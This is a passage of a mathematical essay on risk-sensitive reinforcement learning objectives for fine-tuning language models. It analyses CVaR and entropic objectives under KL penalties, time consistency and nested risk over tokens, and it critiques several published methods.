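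The impossibility theorem does not restrict this case either, because its counterexamples need a chance event or a reward before the choice. One can evaluate a policy's within-prompt CVaR, or any other risk measure, without working backward through later states. But pooling risk across prompts puts a chance event, the draw of the prompt, before the response, so independence can matter again if scores are noisy.

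The choice of distorted mean also doesn't affect how responses are ranked if each response has a fixed score, because every quantile of a response's return is then that score. Risk attitudes can still matter for the policy as a whole, because its scores vary from response to response.

Quantile regression is more likely to be useful. A group of 16 responses contains on average less than one from the worst 5%, so it gives a poor estimate of the 5% quantile. A network trained with the quantile update could combine information from many prompts and training steps, and predict the threshold in the CVaR formula.

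Recent methods for language models use quantiles for other purposes. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) addresses the difficulty of estimating the Gibbs policy's normalizing constant Z. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, replace the group mean in GRPO's advantage with a quantile of the group's scores:

advantage of response i = (score i − K-quantile of the group) / group standard deviation

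They apply it to problems whose answers a program can check, so scores are 0 or 1. The K-quantile is then 0 if at least a fraction K of the responses are wrong, and 1 otherwise. With K = 0.4 and 16 responses, the advantages are as follows.

| Correct responses | GRPO, correct | GRPO, wrong | Quantile, correct | Quantile, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 16 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +2.31 | 0 |
| 12 of 16 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0 | −2.31 |

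The model learns only from its successes on hard prompts and only from its failures on easy ones. With a well-chosen K, about 80% of responses had an advantage of zero.

Wu and colleagues wanted to control entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are. They started from DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty, and found that entropy rose sharply early in training, mostly because of responses with negative advantages. Changing the baseline kept entropy steadier. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, it also raised the share that Qwen3 models solved on the first attempt, while the share solved within 16 attempts stayed about the same.

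Wu and colleagues describe the new weighting as amplifying rare successes, but by their formulas the effect is weaker the rarer the successes are. Compared with GRPO, the new weighting multiplies the total weight on a hard prompt's correct responses by 1/(1 − p), where p is the success rate. The total weight rises by only 7% when 1 of 16 responses is correct, but doubles when half are.

The method also does not maximize a quantile. Subtracting the same constant from every score for a prompt leaves the average policy gradient unchanged, because the probabilities sum to 1. With very large groups and no clipping, the mean and quantile baselines would therefore produce the same average update. The benefits must come from small groups, clipping and the noise in individual updates.

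This also weakens the paper's theoretical result that a baseline of 0 changes entropy the least and a baseline of 1 changes it the most. The proof uses an update formula that omits the average advantage. The exact gradient subtracts this average, which makes the baseline cancel. Wu and colleagues' experiments are better evidence for the method than this proof.

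## Does risk attitude change the best policy under a KL penalty?

Whether risk attitude changes the best policy depends on where the KL penalty goes. If the penalty is outside the risk measure, risk-averse and risk-seeking objectives have different best policies. If it is inside, a risk-averse objective has the same best policy as the plain average, the Gibbs policy, however strong the aversion. Without a penalty, risk attitude doesn't change the best policy.

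These results assume that each response has a fixed score and that the policy can be any probability distribution over the responses the reference model can produce. Real models meet the second assumption only roughly. Unless otherwise stated, the derivations concern a single prompt.

### Without a penalty

A risk measure is monotone if raising some outcomes without lowering any others never lowers its value. The mean, the entropic objective, quantiles and CVaR are all monotone. No policy can produce an outcome above the top score, so always giving a top-scoring response is best under any monotone measure, at every risk level. Ito and Kashima (2024) mention in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence* that the many-step version of this result was already known for problems with deterministic transitions.

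The variance bonus isn't monotone, which is why its best policy in the earlier example failed a quarter of the time. Some monotone measures also have optima other than always giving the top response. The median, for instance, reaches its maximum once the top response has a probability of one half.

Risk attitude matters again if the model cannot reliably produce the top response. Suppose a model's guess at the answer to a question is correct with probability 0.7. A correct guess scores 1, a wrong guess scores 0, and a hedged response always scores 0.6. Guessing has the higher average score, 0.7, but its CVaR at α = 0.5 is only 0.4, so a risk-averse objective favors hedging. Every text still has a fixed score, but the model cannot put all of its probability on the correct guess.

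Jiang and colleagues' formula has no KL penalty, so under the two assumptions their risk parameter can change how training approaches the best policy but not which policy is best.

### KL outside with the entropic objective

With KL outside, the entropic objective is

(1/λ) log Σ π(y) exp(λr(y)) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing. The derivative with respect to π(y) must then be the same for every response. Writing M for the average of exp(λr) under the policy, this condition is

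exp(λr(y)) / (λM) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) = constant

Solving for the policy gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( exp(λr(y)) / (λβM) )

The optimal policy is a Gibbs policy with the score r replaced by exp(λr)/(λM). This transformed score rises most steeply at high values of r when λ is positive and at low values of r when λ is negative. As λ approaches zero, it approaches r plus a constant, which gives the ordinary Gibbs policy. Because M depends on the policy, we have to find a value of M for which the resulting policy gives the same M.

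*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves the general version of this formula for any objective that is concave in the policy, with the objective's derivative in place of the transformed score. The proof also shows why the best policy never drops a response completely. Giving a dropped response a tiny probability ε changes the risk measure by an amount proportional to ε but reduces the penalty by about βε log(1/ε), which is the larger effect once ε is small enough.

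### KL outside with CVaR

For CVaR, the threshold formula does most of the work. With a trial threshold η, the objective is

η − (1/α) E[max(η − r, 0)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

For a fixed η this is an ordinary average minus a KL penalty, with −max(η − r, 0)/α as the score. Its optimum is therefore

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( −max(η − r(y), 0) / (αβ) )

and its value is η + β log E_ref[exp(−max(η − r, 0)/(αβ))]. It remains to choose η. Between two neighboring scores this value is a convex function of η, so it peaks at one end or the other. With finitely many scores, one only has to try each score as the threshold.

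The earlier reference model scores 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. With β = 1 and α = 0.2, the thresholds 0, 1 and 2 give values of 0, 0.90 and 0.81, so the best threshold is 1. The resulting policy scores 0 less than 0.1% of the time, 1 about 67% of the time and 2 about 33% of the time. It almost eliminates the bad responses but leaves the other two groups in their original ratio of two to one, because scores above the threshold count the same as scores at the threshold. The ordinary Gibbs policy scores both 2 (56%) and 0 (3%) more often.

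### Two peaks

The entropic objective is the logarithm of a linear function of the policy, divided by λ. It is concave when λ is positive, and adding the KL penalty makes the whole objective strictly concave, so it has a single peak. When λ is negative, the division makes the entropic objective convex. CVaR is also convex in the policy, because it is the maximum of a set of linear functions, one for each threshold. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) gives the same result for costs, where the sign flips and CVaR is concave, and extends it to weighted mixtures of CVaRs at different levels.

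A convex function minus a KL penalty can have several peaks. Suppose scores are 0 or 1, the reference model succeeds 25% of the time, β = 0.5 and α = 0.5. The worst half of outcomes are all failures until the success rate p passes 0.5, so CVaR is 0 up to that point and 2p − 1 beyond it. The objective is 0 at the reference policy and falls to −0.07 as p rises to 0.5, because the penalty grows while CVaR stays at 0. It then climbs to a second peak of 0.33 at p = 0.95.

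The best policy thus succeeds 95% of the time, but training that starts from the reference model and follows the exact gradient would stay at 25%. Drawing more samples would not help, because the objective causes the problem.

### Which prompts each objective improves

The formulas simplify when scores are only 0 or 1. Let q be the reference model's success rate, p the new one, and S the rate at which the risk measure rises as p rises. The condition for an optimum is then

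log( p / (1 − p) ) = log( q / (1 − q) ) + S/β

For the mean, S is always 1. For the entropic objective with λ = 2, S falls from 3.19 when the model always fails to 0.43 when it always succeeds. With λ = −2, S rises from 0.43 to 3.19 over the same range. For CVaR at α = 0.5, S is 0 when the success rate is below one half and 2 when it is above. The table gives the best success rates at β = 0.5, using the higher peak where there are two.

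| Reference success rate | Mean | Entropic, λ = +2 | Entropic, λ = −2 | CVaR, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | **0.17** | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | **0.45** | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.57 | **0.99** | 0.95 |
| 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.89 | **1.00** | 0.99 |

Compared with maximizing the mean, risk seeking raises the odds of success more when success is rare under the reference policy and less when it is common. At a reference rate of 1%, it multiplies the odds by about 21, compared with 7.4 for the mean objective. At 25%, it multiplies them by only 4. The two objectives give the same policy at a reference rate of about 7%. Once success is likely, making it more likely adds little to the risk-seeking objective, so the KL penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference.

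Risk aversion does the opposite, and CVaR is the most extreme case. It leaves the success rates on the 1% and 10% prompts unchanged, because a policy would incur a large penalty before the worst half of its outcomes included any successes. The best policy stays at 11% when the reference rate is 11%, but jumps to 88% when it is 12%. The entropic objective at λ = −2 makes a similar jump, and has two peaks for reference rates between about 13% and 21%.

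A cautious objective neglects the prompts on which the model is most likely to fail. This is because when nearly all responses to a prompt fail, the low score is almost certain, so there is little within-prompt risk to avoid.

With right-or-wrong scores, ordinary training could produce the same policies by using a different KL weight β for each prompt. At λ = 2, the equivalent β is 0.33 for the 1% prompt and 0.73 for the 25% prompt. For CVaR, it is infinite for the 1% prompt and 0.25 for the 25% prompt. The equivalence fails with three or more score levels, as in the CVaR example where two groups of responses kept their original ratio.

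### KL inside cancels risk aversion

With KL inside, the return of a response is its score minus its own share of the penalty:

G(y) = r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Under the Gibbs policy, π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, the logarithm equals r(y)/β − log Z. The score cancels, which leaves

G(y) = β log Z for every response

With the earlier reference model and β = 1, the numbers are as follows.

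| Score | Reference probability | Gibbs probability | Penalty | Score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.03 | −1.37 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.41 | −0.37 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 1.37 |

The penalties exactly offset the differences in score, so the penalized return has no spread at all.

Now take any risk measure ρ that never exceeds the mean and assigns a sure amount its own value. For any policy π,

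ρ(G) ≤ E_π[G] = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*) ≤ β log Z

The first inequality holds by assumption. The equality uses the same rearrangement that produced the Gibbs policy earlier, a step *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) also uses. The last step holds because a KL divergence is never negative. The Gibbs policy attains the upper bound because its return is always β log Z. No other policy attains it, so the Gibbs policy is the unique best policy for the measure at every risk level.

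The proof covers CVaR at every α above 0, the entropic objective at every negative λ, EVaR, and the mean minus any multiple of the variance. It therefore covers the objective of Liu and colleagues, which takes the CVaR separately for each prompt with the KL penalty inside it, so the exact optimum of that objective doesn't depend on α. The trained model may still vary with α if training stops short of the optimum or the model cannot represent it.

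The proof doesn't cover quantiles because they can exceed the mean, and maximizing a quantile can perversely make bad responses more common. If each score in the same example belongs to a single response, the policy that maximizes the 0.2 quantile of G gives the worst response exactly 20% of the time, twice as often as the reference model. The quantile doesn't depend on how low G is in that 20%, so the policy can move probability from the other responses to the worst one, which lowers the others' penalties. The quantile rises from 1.37 to 1.57.

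Whether a risk-averse measure changes the optimum therefore depends on the choice between KL inside and KL outside. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) describes a common setup in which the training program treats the penalty as a separate loss and omits the gradient term that would come from treating it as a reward. Applying CVaR to the scores in this setup is closer to KL outside.

### Earlier forms of the constancy result

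The result that the penalized return is constant predates language model fine-tuning. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) treats a single choice with a KL penalty as a game against an imaginary opponent who changes the rewards. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) extends the analysis to many steps and other penalties.

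In their account, the opponent's best reply to a policy lowers each action's reward by β log(π/π_ref) (they write 1/β for β). In the table, the opponent lowers the top response's reward by 0.63 and raises the worst response's by 1.37. All responses then have the same reward, so the agent is indifferent between them, as players are in a mixed-strategy equilibrium.

Brekelmans and colleagues also derive a guarantee about errors in the scores. Suppose each response's true score is its measured score minus Δ(y), which can be negative. If the average of exp(Δ/β) under the reference model is at most 1, the policy's average true score is at least its penalized objective, here 1.37. Ordinary KL-penalized training therefore already protects against a limited set of scoring errors. This may help explain why adding risk aversion to the penalized return adds nothing, although the guarantee concerns wrong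 scores and not the spread of correct ones.

A many-step version appeared in 2017 under the name path consistency. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that earn a bonus for keeping their choices random, with weight τ. For deterministic transitions, they proved that the optimal policy π* and the optimal values V satisfy

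V(s) − γV(s′) = r(s, a) − τ log π*(a | s)

for every action, including ones the agent would rarely take. Without discounting, adding these equations along an episode cancels all the values in between. The total reward minus τ times the log-probability of the actions is then the same for every path from a given start to the end. Nachum and colleagues also proved the converse: a policy and a set of values that satisfy the equation everywhere must be optimal. Their training method therefore minimizes the squared error in the equation, and can use actions from any source. *Trust-PCL* (2017) added a reference policy, which brings the result close to the fine-tuning setting.

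For language models, *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) uses the term "generation consistency" for the property that, at the optimum, score minus penalty depends only on the prompt. In a small test with responses drawn from the reference model, the paper's algorithm, AGRO, converged to the Gibbs policy, but the usual KL-penalized policy gradient did not.

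*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that, to leave the optimal policy unchanged, an update using another policy's responses must either weight whole responses by how likely each policy was to generate them or combine the KL penalty with a baseline of β log Z. The second option works because, at the optimum, score minus penalty minus baseline is zero for every response, so it does not matter which policy generated them.

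Ito and Kashima come closest to the risk-sensitive result. They put the log-probability of the actions inside an exponential utility and prove that, with deterministic transitions, the risk-neutral optimum remains optimal for every degree of risk aversion and for risk seeking up to a limit. They point out that this does not follow from the result without a penalty. The penalty makes the best policy random, and risk attitude would normally matter when the policy is random.

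### Pooling prompts

When CVaR pools responses to many prompts, the Gibbs policy's penalized returns vary. The return is constant within each prompt, but its value, β log Z(x), differs between prompts. This raises the question of whether the cancellation still holds.

The Gibbs policy is still optimal. Fix a threshold η and consider one prompt x. The shortfall max(η − G, 0) is a convex function of G, so by Jensen's inequality its average is at least max(η − E[G], 0). Since E[G] is at most β log Z(x),

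E[max(η − G, 0)] ≥ max(η − β log Z(x), 0)

The Gibbs policy makes this an equality for every prompt and threshold at once. No policy has a smaller average shortfall, so none has a higher pooled CVaR.

However, the optimum is no longer unique. Suppose β log Z is 1 on a hard prompt and 5 on an equally common easy one. At α = 0.5, the worst half of the returns comes from the hard prompt, and the best pooled CVaR is 1. On the easy prompt, any policy whose penalized returns all stay at or above 1 does equally well. Pooling can therefore remove the incentive to improve returns on easy prompts, but it gives no incentive to be more cautious than the Gibbs policy on hard ones.

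This proof doesn't cover the algorithm of Chaudhary and colleagues, which chooses its tail by the scores before subtracting any penalty.

### Risk seeking with KL inside

A risk-seeking measure can exceed the mean, so the proof for risk aversion says nothing about it. For the entropic objective, we can calculate directly. The definition of the Gibbs policy gives exp(λG) = (Zπ*/π)^(λβ), and the objective becomes

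β log Z + (1/λ) log Σ π(y)^(1 − λβ) π*(y)^(λβ)

There are three ranges of λβ.

When λ is positive and λβ is below 1, Hölder's inequality bounds the sum above by (Σπ)^(1 − λβ) (Σπ*)^(λβ) = 1, with equality only when π = π*. The logarithm is therefore at most zero, and the Gibbs policy is again the unique optimum, so mild risk seeking doesn't change the best policy either.

**Exactly 1.** π(y) drops out of the sum, leaving Σ π*(y) over the responses that π can produce. Every policy that gives all responses nonzero probability therefore has the same value, β log Z, even if it makes good responses very unlikely.

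When λβ is above 1, the exponent 1 − λβ is negative, so the sum grows without limit as the probability of some response approaches zero, and the objective has no best policy. Suppose the reference model scores 0 or 1 with equal chance, β = 1 and λ = 2. The Gibbs policy has a value of 0.62, while a policy that scores 1 only once in a million tries has a value of 7.2. The penalized return in that rare case is 14.1, and the exponential utility makes it dominate the average. Optimizing this objective would therefore reward the model for making good responses extremely rare.

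In practice, the limit on λ is high. *DeepSeekMath* uses a KL weight of 0.04, so the objective becomes flat only when λ reaches 25, provided that scores and penalty use the same scale.

The sum is also a known measure of distance between distributions. The Rényi divergence of order a is

D_a(π‖π*) = (1/(a − 1)) log Σ π(y)^a π*(y)^(1 − a)

and it becomes the KL divergence as a approaches 1. The objective is then β log Z − β D_a(π‖π*), with a = 1 − λβ. An order above 1 corresponds to risk aversion, and an order between 0 and 1 to risk seeking. At order 0, according to the formula in *Stepwise Variational Inference with Vine Copulas* (2026), the divergence depends only on which outcomes have any probability, which is why the objective goes flat there.

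Statisticians use the same objective to approximate complicated distributions. *Rényi Divergence Variational Inference* (Li and Turner, 2016) introduced it as a family that runs from the standard lower bound on the log-likelihood to the log-likelihood itself. The paper also covers negative orders, which correspond to λβ above 1.

### Where the cancellation fails

When the model cannot reach the Gibbs policy, the distance in the Rényi form cannot be zero, and its order determines which reachable policy is best. Suppose β = 1 and the Gibbs policy gives 49% to each of two good responses and 2% to a bad one. The model can reach only two policies. The narrow one gives 98% to the first good response and 1% to each of the other two responses. The broad one gives 40% to each good response and 20% to the bad one. Their values fall short of the Gibbs policy's by the following amounts.

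| λ | Narrow policy | Broad policy |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | **0.68** | 1.51 |
| 0 | 0.63 | **0.30** |
| +0.9 | 0.15 | **0.02** |

The narrow policy, which almost never gives one of the good responses but also rarely gives the bad one, scores higher under the risk-averse objective. The broad policy scores higher under the other two objectives. *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (Kataoka, Teranishi and Fujisaki, 2026) describes the same pattern for systems that move continuously under random disturbances. Its equivalence requires the control cost to change with the risk parameter, so it doesn't imply that the optimum stays the same when only risk aversion changes.

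Noisy scores also bring risk attitude back. The penalty can offset differences between responses, but it cannot offset chance variation in the score of a single response. Repeating the calculation with a random score, for λβ below 1, gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( c(y) / β )

where c(y) is the certainty equivalent of the response's score at λ. Ito and Kashima derive the many-step counterpart, in which the certainty equivalent covers the random next state. In the earlier example of a noisy grader, one response always scored 1 and the other 0 or 2 with equal chance. If the reference model gives each a probability of 50% and β = 0.5, the safe response rises to 70% with λ = −1 and falls to 30% with λ = +1.

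A smaller failure comes from how some programs compute the penalty. To avoid favoring short responses, *Distill Where the Student Goes* averages its penalty over the tokens of a response, where the exact formula adds them up. If each log-ratio is divided by the response's length L, then by the same derivative condition, the penalized return at the risk-neutral optimum is a constant plus β/L. Shorter responses then have slightly higher returns, and because some spread remains, a risk-averse measure can shift the optimum. With β = 1, the returns for responses of 100 and 1,000 tokens differ by only 0.009.

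## Does time inconsistency arise when a model writes one response?

Time inconsistency can arise when a model writes one response, but it doesn't make the best policy hard to compute, as it does in the classical setting. It causes harm only if some part of the method solves the problem again from a partial response. The Gibbs policy is time-consistent from every partial response. The entropic objective is time-consistent in the classical theory, but becomes inconsistent when the KL penalty is placed outside it.

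### A response as a sequence of tokens

*From r to Q* (2024) uses both views of text generation introduced earlier, treating either the whole response or each token as an action. *CPGD* (2025) points out that with only one turn, treating the whole response as one action makes transition probabilities unnecessary.

In the token-level view, transitions are deterministic and the state contains the full history. Classical CVaR methods track how much more reward the agent needs to reach a target, because an ordinary state doesn't show how much it has already received. Here the agent receives no reward until the end of the response, so the amount it still needs doesn't change as it writes.

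In the earlier coin game, the agent dropped its plan because a coin had ruled out the payoff of 7. In a single response, only the model's own tokens can rule out payoffs. Without a KL penalty, the best policy always gives a top-scoring response, so every partial response it reaches can still be completed into a top-scoring one, and doing so is still best. Time inconsistency can therefore arise only if the model has a reason to keep randomizing, and the KL penalty gives it that reason.

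### Training without a Bellman equation

Since the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, a policy gradient for the whole response is

∇J = E[ w(y) Σ ∇ log π(token | text so far) ]

where the sum runs over the tokens of y. The weight w(y) depends on the objective:

- For the average, it is the score r(y).
- For the entropic objective, it is exp(λr(y))/(λM), where M is the average of exp(λr) over responses to the prompt.
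- For CVaR, it is −max(z − r(y), 0)/α, where z is the quantile at level α.

Every token in a response gets the same weight, which depends only on the final score and at most one number, M or z, that describes the scores of complete responses. Computing the weight doesn't use the value of a partial response, so there is no Bellman equation to solve and no backward induction that could fail.

In *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures*, Tamar, Chow and colleagues (2015) estimate the gradient of static risk from sampled returns alone. For nested risk, they also need a critic, a second model that estimates the value of each state.

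This removes the classical obstacle to computing a solution, but another remains. An objective with the KL penalty outside the CVaR term can have two peaks, and a gradient method can stop at the lower one.

### The Gibbs policy from any partial response

Whether the solution is consistent is a separate matter. Call the first few tokens of a response its opening, o. The KL divergence between two models splits into a part for the opening and a part for what follows:

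KL(π‖π_ref) = KL(openings) + Σ π(o) KL(continuations after o)

*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) uses this chain rule and states when it applies token by token. The expected sum of the token divergences equals the divergence for the whole response if both use the same distribution over complete responses, including the end token.

The average score splits in the same way, so the ordinary objective becomes

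Σ π(o) { E[r | o] − β KL(continuations after o) } − β KL(openings)

The expression in braces is the original problem started from o, with the same β. The factor π(o) scales it but doesn't affect which continuation is best, so the best plan made at the prompt matches the best plan made after any opening.

Suppose there are four equally likely responses, two for each of two openings. One response with the first opening scores 1 and the other three score 0. With β = 0.5, the Gibbs policy gives the good response a probability of 0.71 and each of the others about 0.10. Given the first opening, the good response's probability is 0.88. If we solve the problem afresh from that opening, its probability is e²/(e² + 1), which is also 0.88.

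The best achievable value from an opening has the same form as the value from the prompt:

V(o) = β log E_ref[ exp(r/β) | o ]

*PITA* (2025) proves that the resulting policy is optimal by induction from the last token backward. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the backward pass is unnecessary when transitions are deterministic. One can sample many completions of a partial response o from the reference model and compute V(o) directly from their final scores. The optimal policy then weights each possible next token by its reference probability times exp(V/β), where V is the value of the text after adding that token.

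In the example, V is 0.72 after the first opening and 0 after the second. V is higher than the average score after the first opening, 0.5, because it is a risk-seeking certainty equivalent. This difference matters for methods that steer a model while it writes. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) values a partial response by the average score of the base model's completions, which, as Zhou and colleagues point out, doesn't solve the KL-penalized problem in general. In the example, using the average score would make the model choose the first opening 73% of the time instead of 81%, and produce the good response 64% of the time instead of 71%.

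Their method trains a network to predict, from each partial response, the whole distribution of the reference model's final scores. This distribution doesn't depend on β, so one network works for every β. In their experiments, a value network with 1 billion parameters improved the output of a model with 70 billion. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the method was more accurate than earlier value-based methods and had a smaller KL divergence.

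Two training methods can have the same optimum but differ in how well they find it. Zhou and colleagues also tested the methods on finding a path through a star-shaped graph with d arms. Ordinary pretraining teaches the model to guess the first step, which succeeds 1/d of the time. The response-level policy gradient method REINFORCE never improved on this rate, while both value-based methods came close to solving the task.

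### The entropic objective with KL outside

Suppose the policy for the same four responses instead maximizes the entropic objective with λ = 2, with the KL penalty (β = 0.5) subtracted outside it. By the earlier formula for this case, the best policy gives the good response a probability of 0.569 and each of the others 0.144. The first opening has a probability of 0.713, so after that opening the good response has a probability of 0.569/0.713, or 0.80.

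Solving the problem again from the first opening gives a different answer. The reference model's success rate is now 0.5 instead of 0.25, and the best success rate is 0.75.

| Success rate after the first opening | Value at the prompt | Value after the first opening |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (the plan) | **0.652** | 0.809 |
| 0.75 (solved again) | 0.649 | **0.813** |

Both rows use the same probabilities for the two openings and the same continuations after the second one. The switch to 0.75 improves the value after the first opening and doesn't change the value after the second, but it still lowers the value at the prompt. The usual formal definition of time consistency rules this out. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures* (Coache and Jaimungal, 2022) states the definition for costs. If two cost sequences are identical up to some later time, and the first is no riskier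 than the second from then on, the first must not be riskier at the start.

Exponential utility is consistent by itself, and so is an average KL penalty. The trouble comes from combining them. Looking ahead from the prompt, the entropic part weights each opening by its probability times M_o/M, where M_o is the average of exp(λr) after that opening. The penalty weights each opening by its probability alone. The plan therefore behaves after opening o as if the KL weight were

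β M / M_o

After the first opening, M_o is 6.10 and M is 4.64, so the original plan's effective KL weight is 0.38. Solving again from that point uses the full weight of 0.5, which keeps the model closer to the reference. In general, a risk-seeking plan moves further from the reference after promising openings than a fresh solution would, and less far after poor ones.

The loss in this example is tiny, but it can be much larger with CVaR. Suppose the first opening has a reference probability of 20% and half the time leads to a score of 1, while every response after the second opening scores 0. The overall success rate is 10%. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.5, the best plan at the prompt leaves the reference model unchanged, as calculated earlier, so the success rate after the first opening stays at 50%. Solving again from that opening raises it to 98%. If the model follows this new plan, CVaR at the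 prompt is still 0, and the extra drift adds a penalty of 0.06.

A simple solution is to compute M once at the prompt and keep that value. With M fixed at 4.64, exp(λr)/(λM) is an ordinary score, and its Gibbs policy gives 0.80 from the first opening too. For CVaR, the value to keep is the threshold, as in the classical method.

### KL inside restores consistency

When the KL penalty is inside the risk measure, the penalty for the opening of a response is the same for every continuation. Adding a constant to the return shifts CVaR, the entropic objective and the mean minus a variance penalty by that constant, so the opening's penalty doesn't affect which way of continuing is best. Choosing how to continue is therefore the original problem restricted to responses that begin with that opening. For a risk-averse measure, the solution is again the Gibbs policy, which is time-consistent.

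In the four-response example, the Gibbs policy raises the probability of the first opening from 0.50 to 0.81, at a penalty of 0.24. Subtracting this from the opening's value of 0.72 leaves 0.48. The second opening has a value of 0 but a penalty of −0.48, because the policy has made it rarer, so it also comes to 0.48. Since the two openings are equally good after the penalty, a cautious agent has no reason to reconsider once it sees which one was sampled. For a single response with a fixed score, time-consistent risk aversion leaves the policy unchanged, and any form that does change the policy may be inconsistent.

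### Critics, step rewards and search

A trained model samples from fixed probabilities and doesn't solve its objective again partway through a response. A time-inconsistent objective therefore causes no problems if training always scores complete responses and compares them at the prompt. Several common additions to this setup violate that condition.

PPO's critic predicts the final score from a partial response. If the algorithm only subtracts that prediction as a baseline, the average gradient stays the same. But many implementations also replace part of the actual outcome with the prediction to reduce noise. For the entropic objective, the critic should then predict the average of exp(λr), and the algorithm should divide by the prompt's M. Dividing by a new M at each partial response would push the success rate in the example toward 0.75.

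When individual reasoning steps are rewarded, past rewards matter again, except under exponential utility without discounting, where they factor out. With CVaR, the threshold for future rewards should fall by the amount of reward already received, so a critic that considers only future rewards uses the wrong threshold. If the step scorer is fixed, the text so far determines the past rewards, so a critic that takes this text as input could learn the correction, but only if its training target includes those rewards.

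Search methods generate several continuations of a partial response and keep the most promising. Applying CVaR separately to each set of continuations means solving the CVaR problem again at every branch. The same happens in training if an algorithm samples a group of responses that share an opening and computes risk weights within that group.

### Nested risk over tokens

Applying a risk measure again at every token would guarantee time consistency, but the result depends heavily on the response's length. At each token, CVaR can reweight outcomes by a factor of up to 1/α. Over T tokens, these factors can multiply to 1/αᵀ, so nested CVaR can put all its weight on a tail with probability αᵀ.

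Suppose α = 0.9, which is barely cautious for a single choice, and a response has 100 tokens, so αᵀ is about 0.00003. Suppose also that one response scores 0 and all others score 1, and that each token of the bad response has a 90% chance given the text before it. The model writes the bad response about 3 times in 100,000. The static CVaR at 0.9 is 0.99997, but the nested CVaR is 0. At the last token, the worst 90% of continuations all complete the bad response, so the text before that token gets a value of 0. The same happens at each earlier token, back to the prompt.

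*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives a similar example with few steps. At α = 0.1, a nested agent accepts a guaranteed loss of 4 to avoid a loss of 5 whose probability is only 0.001 even halfway through the problem. This possible loss barely affects the static CVaR.

Raising α to make each token's risk adjustment less cautious only partly helps, because one α cannot suit both short and long responses. For a response of T tokens, the nested CVaR of the reward is never below the static CVaR at level αᵀ, since reweighting each token's probability by at most 1/α reweights the whole response by at most 1/αᵀ. *Bounds for nested law invariant coherent risk measures* (Xin and Shapiro, 2012) studies lower and upper bounds for a broader class of nested risk measures. With α = 0.977, the lower bound for 100 tokens is the static CVaR at about 0.1, but for 1,000 tokens it is the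 static CVaR at about one in ten billion.

Nested CVaR also depends on how the tokenizer divides the text. Suppose a model gives four responses with equal chance, of which one scores 0 and three score 1. If each response is a single token, CVaR at α = 0.5 is 0.5. If each response is two tokens with two options each, the nested CVaR is 0. One first token leads to the failure half the time, so the CVaR after it is 0, and that token is the worst half of the first tokens. *Time consistency of dynamic risk measures* shows that this dependence extends beyond CVaR. Among nested measures built from coherent ones that depend only on the distribution of outcomes, only the average and the worst case still depend only on that distribution after nesting.

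The entropic objective isn't coherent, so this theorem doesn't cover it. Without discounting, nesting leaves its value unchanged, so the response's length and tokenization don't matter. Nested CVaR also has no effect on the optimum when the KL penalty is inside the risk measure. The earlier cancellation proof requires only that the risk measure never exceed the mean and that it give a sure amount its own value, and nested CVaR meets both conditions.

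### Nested risk in preference optimization

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, bring nested risk into direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. It uses β log(π/π_ref) as each response's score and raises the score of the preferred response relative to the other, without a separate reward model. The new method, Ra-DPO, starts from the recursion

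Q(text, token) = reward + Φ( V(text + token) )
V(text) = E[ Q(text, token) ]

where Φ is a risk measure such as CVaR. But once the model has chosen a token, the next text is certain. V is then a single number, and CVaR returns it unchanged. The draw of the token is the only random event, and the second line takes its plain average. As written, this is the ordinary Bellman equation. The paper's appendix expands it differently, with Φ applied to the random token, and the later derivation also uses that version.

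The final loss contains, for each response, the term

Σ Φ[ log( π_ref(z | text so far) / π(z | text so far) ) ], with z drawn from π_ref

The sum adds one-step risk measures across positions in the response instead of nesting them, so caution doesn't compound as it did over the 100 tokens. If Φ is the average, each term is the KL divergence from the reference model to the trained one, as in an earlier method, TDPO. Ra-DPO replaces that average with a measure that emphasizes the tokens on which the two models disagree most in one direction. The risk here is drift from the reference model, not a low score for the response.

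One step of the derivation replaces −Φ(log(π/π_ref)) with Φ(log(π_ref/π)), which is correct when Φ is an average but not when it is CVaR. For example, if a log-ratio is −1 or 3 with equal chance, its upper half averages 3, and negating that gives −3. Negating the log-ratio first gives 1 or −3, whose upper half averages 1. The loss may still work as a regularizer, but it doesn't follow from the nested objective.

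In the first of two versions, the loss falls when drift along the preferred response increases, which is odd for a method meant to limit drift. The second version blocks the gradient of that term, so only the penalty on drift along the rejected response remains.

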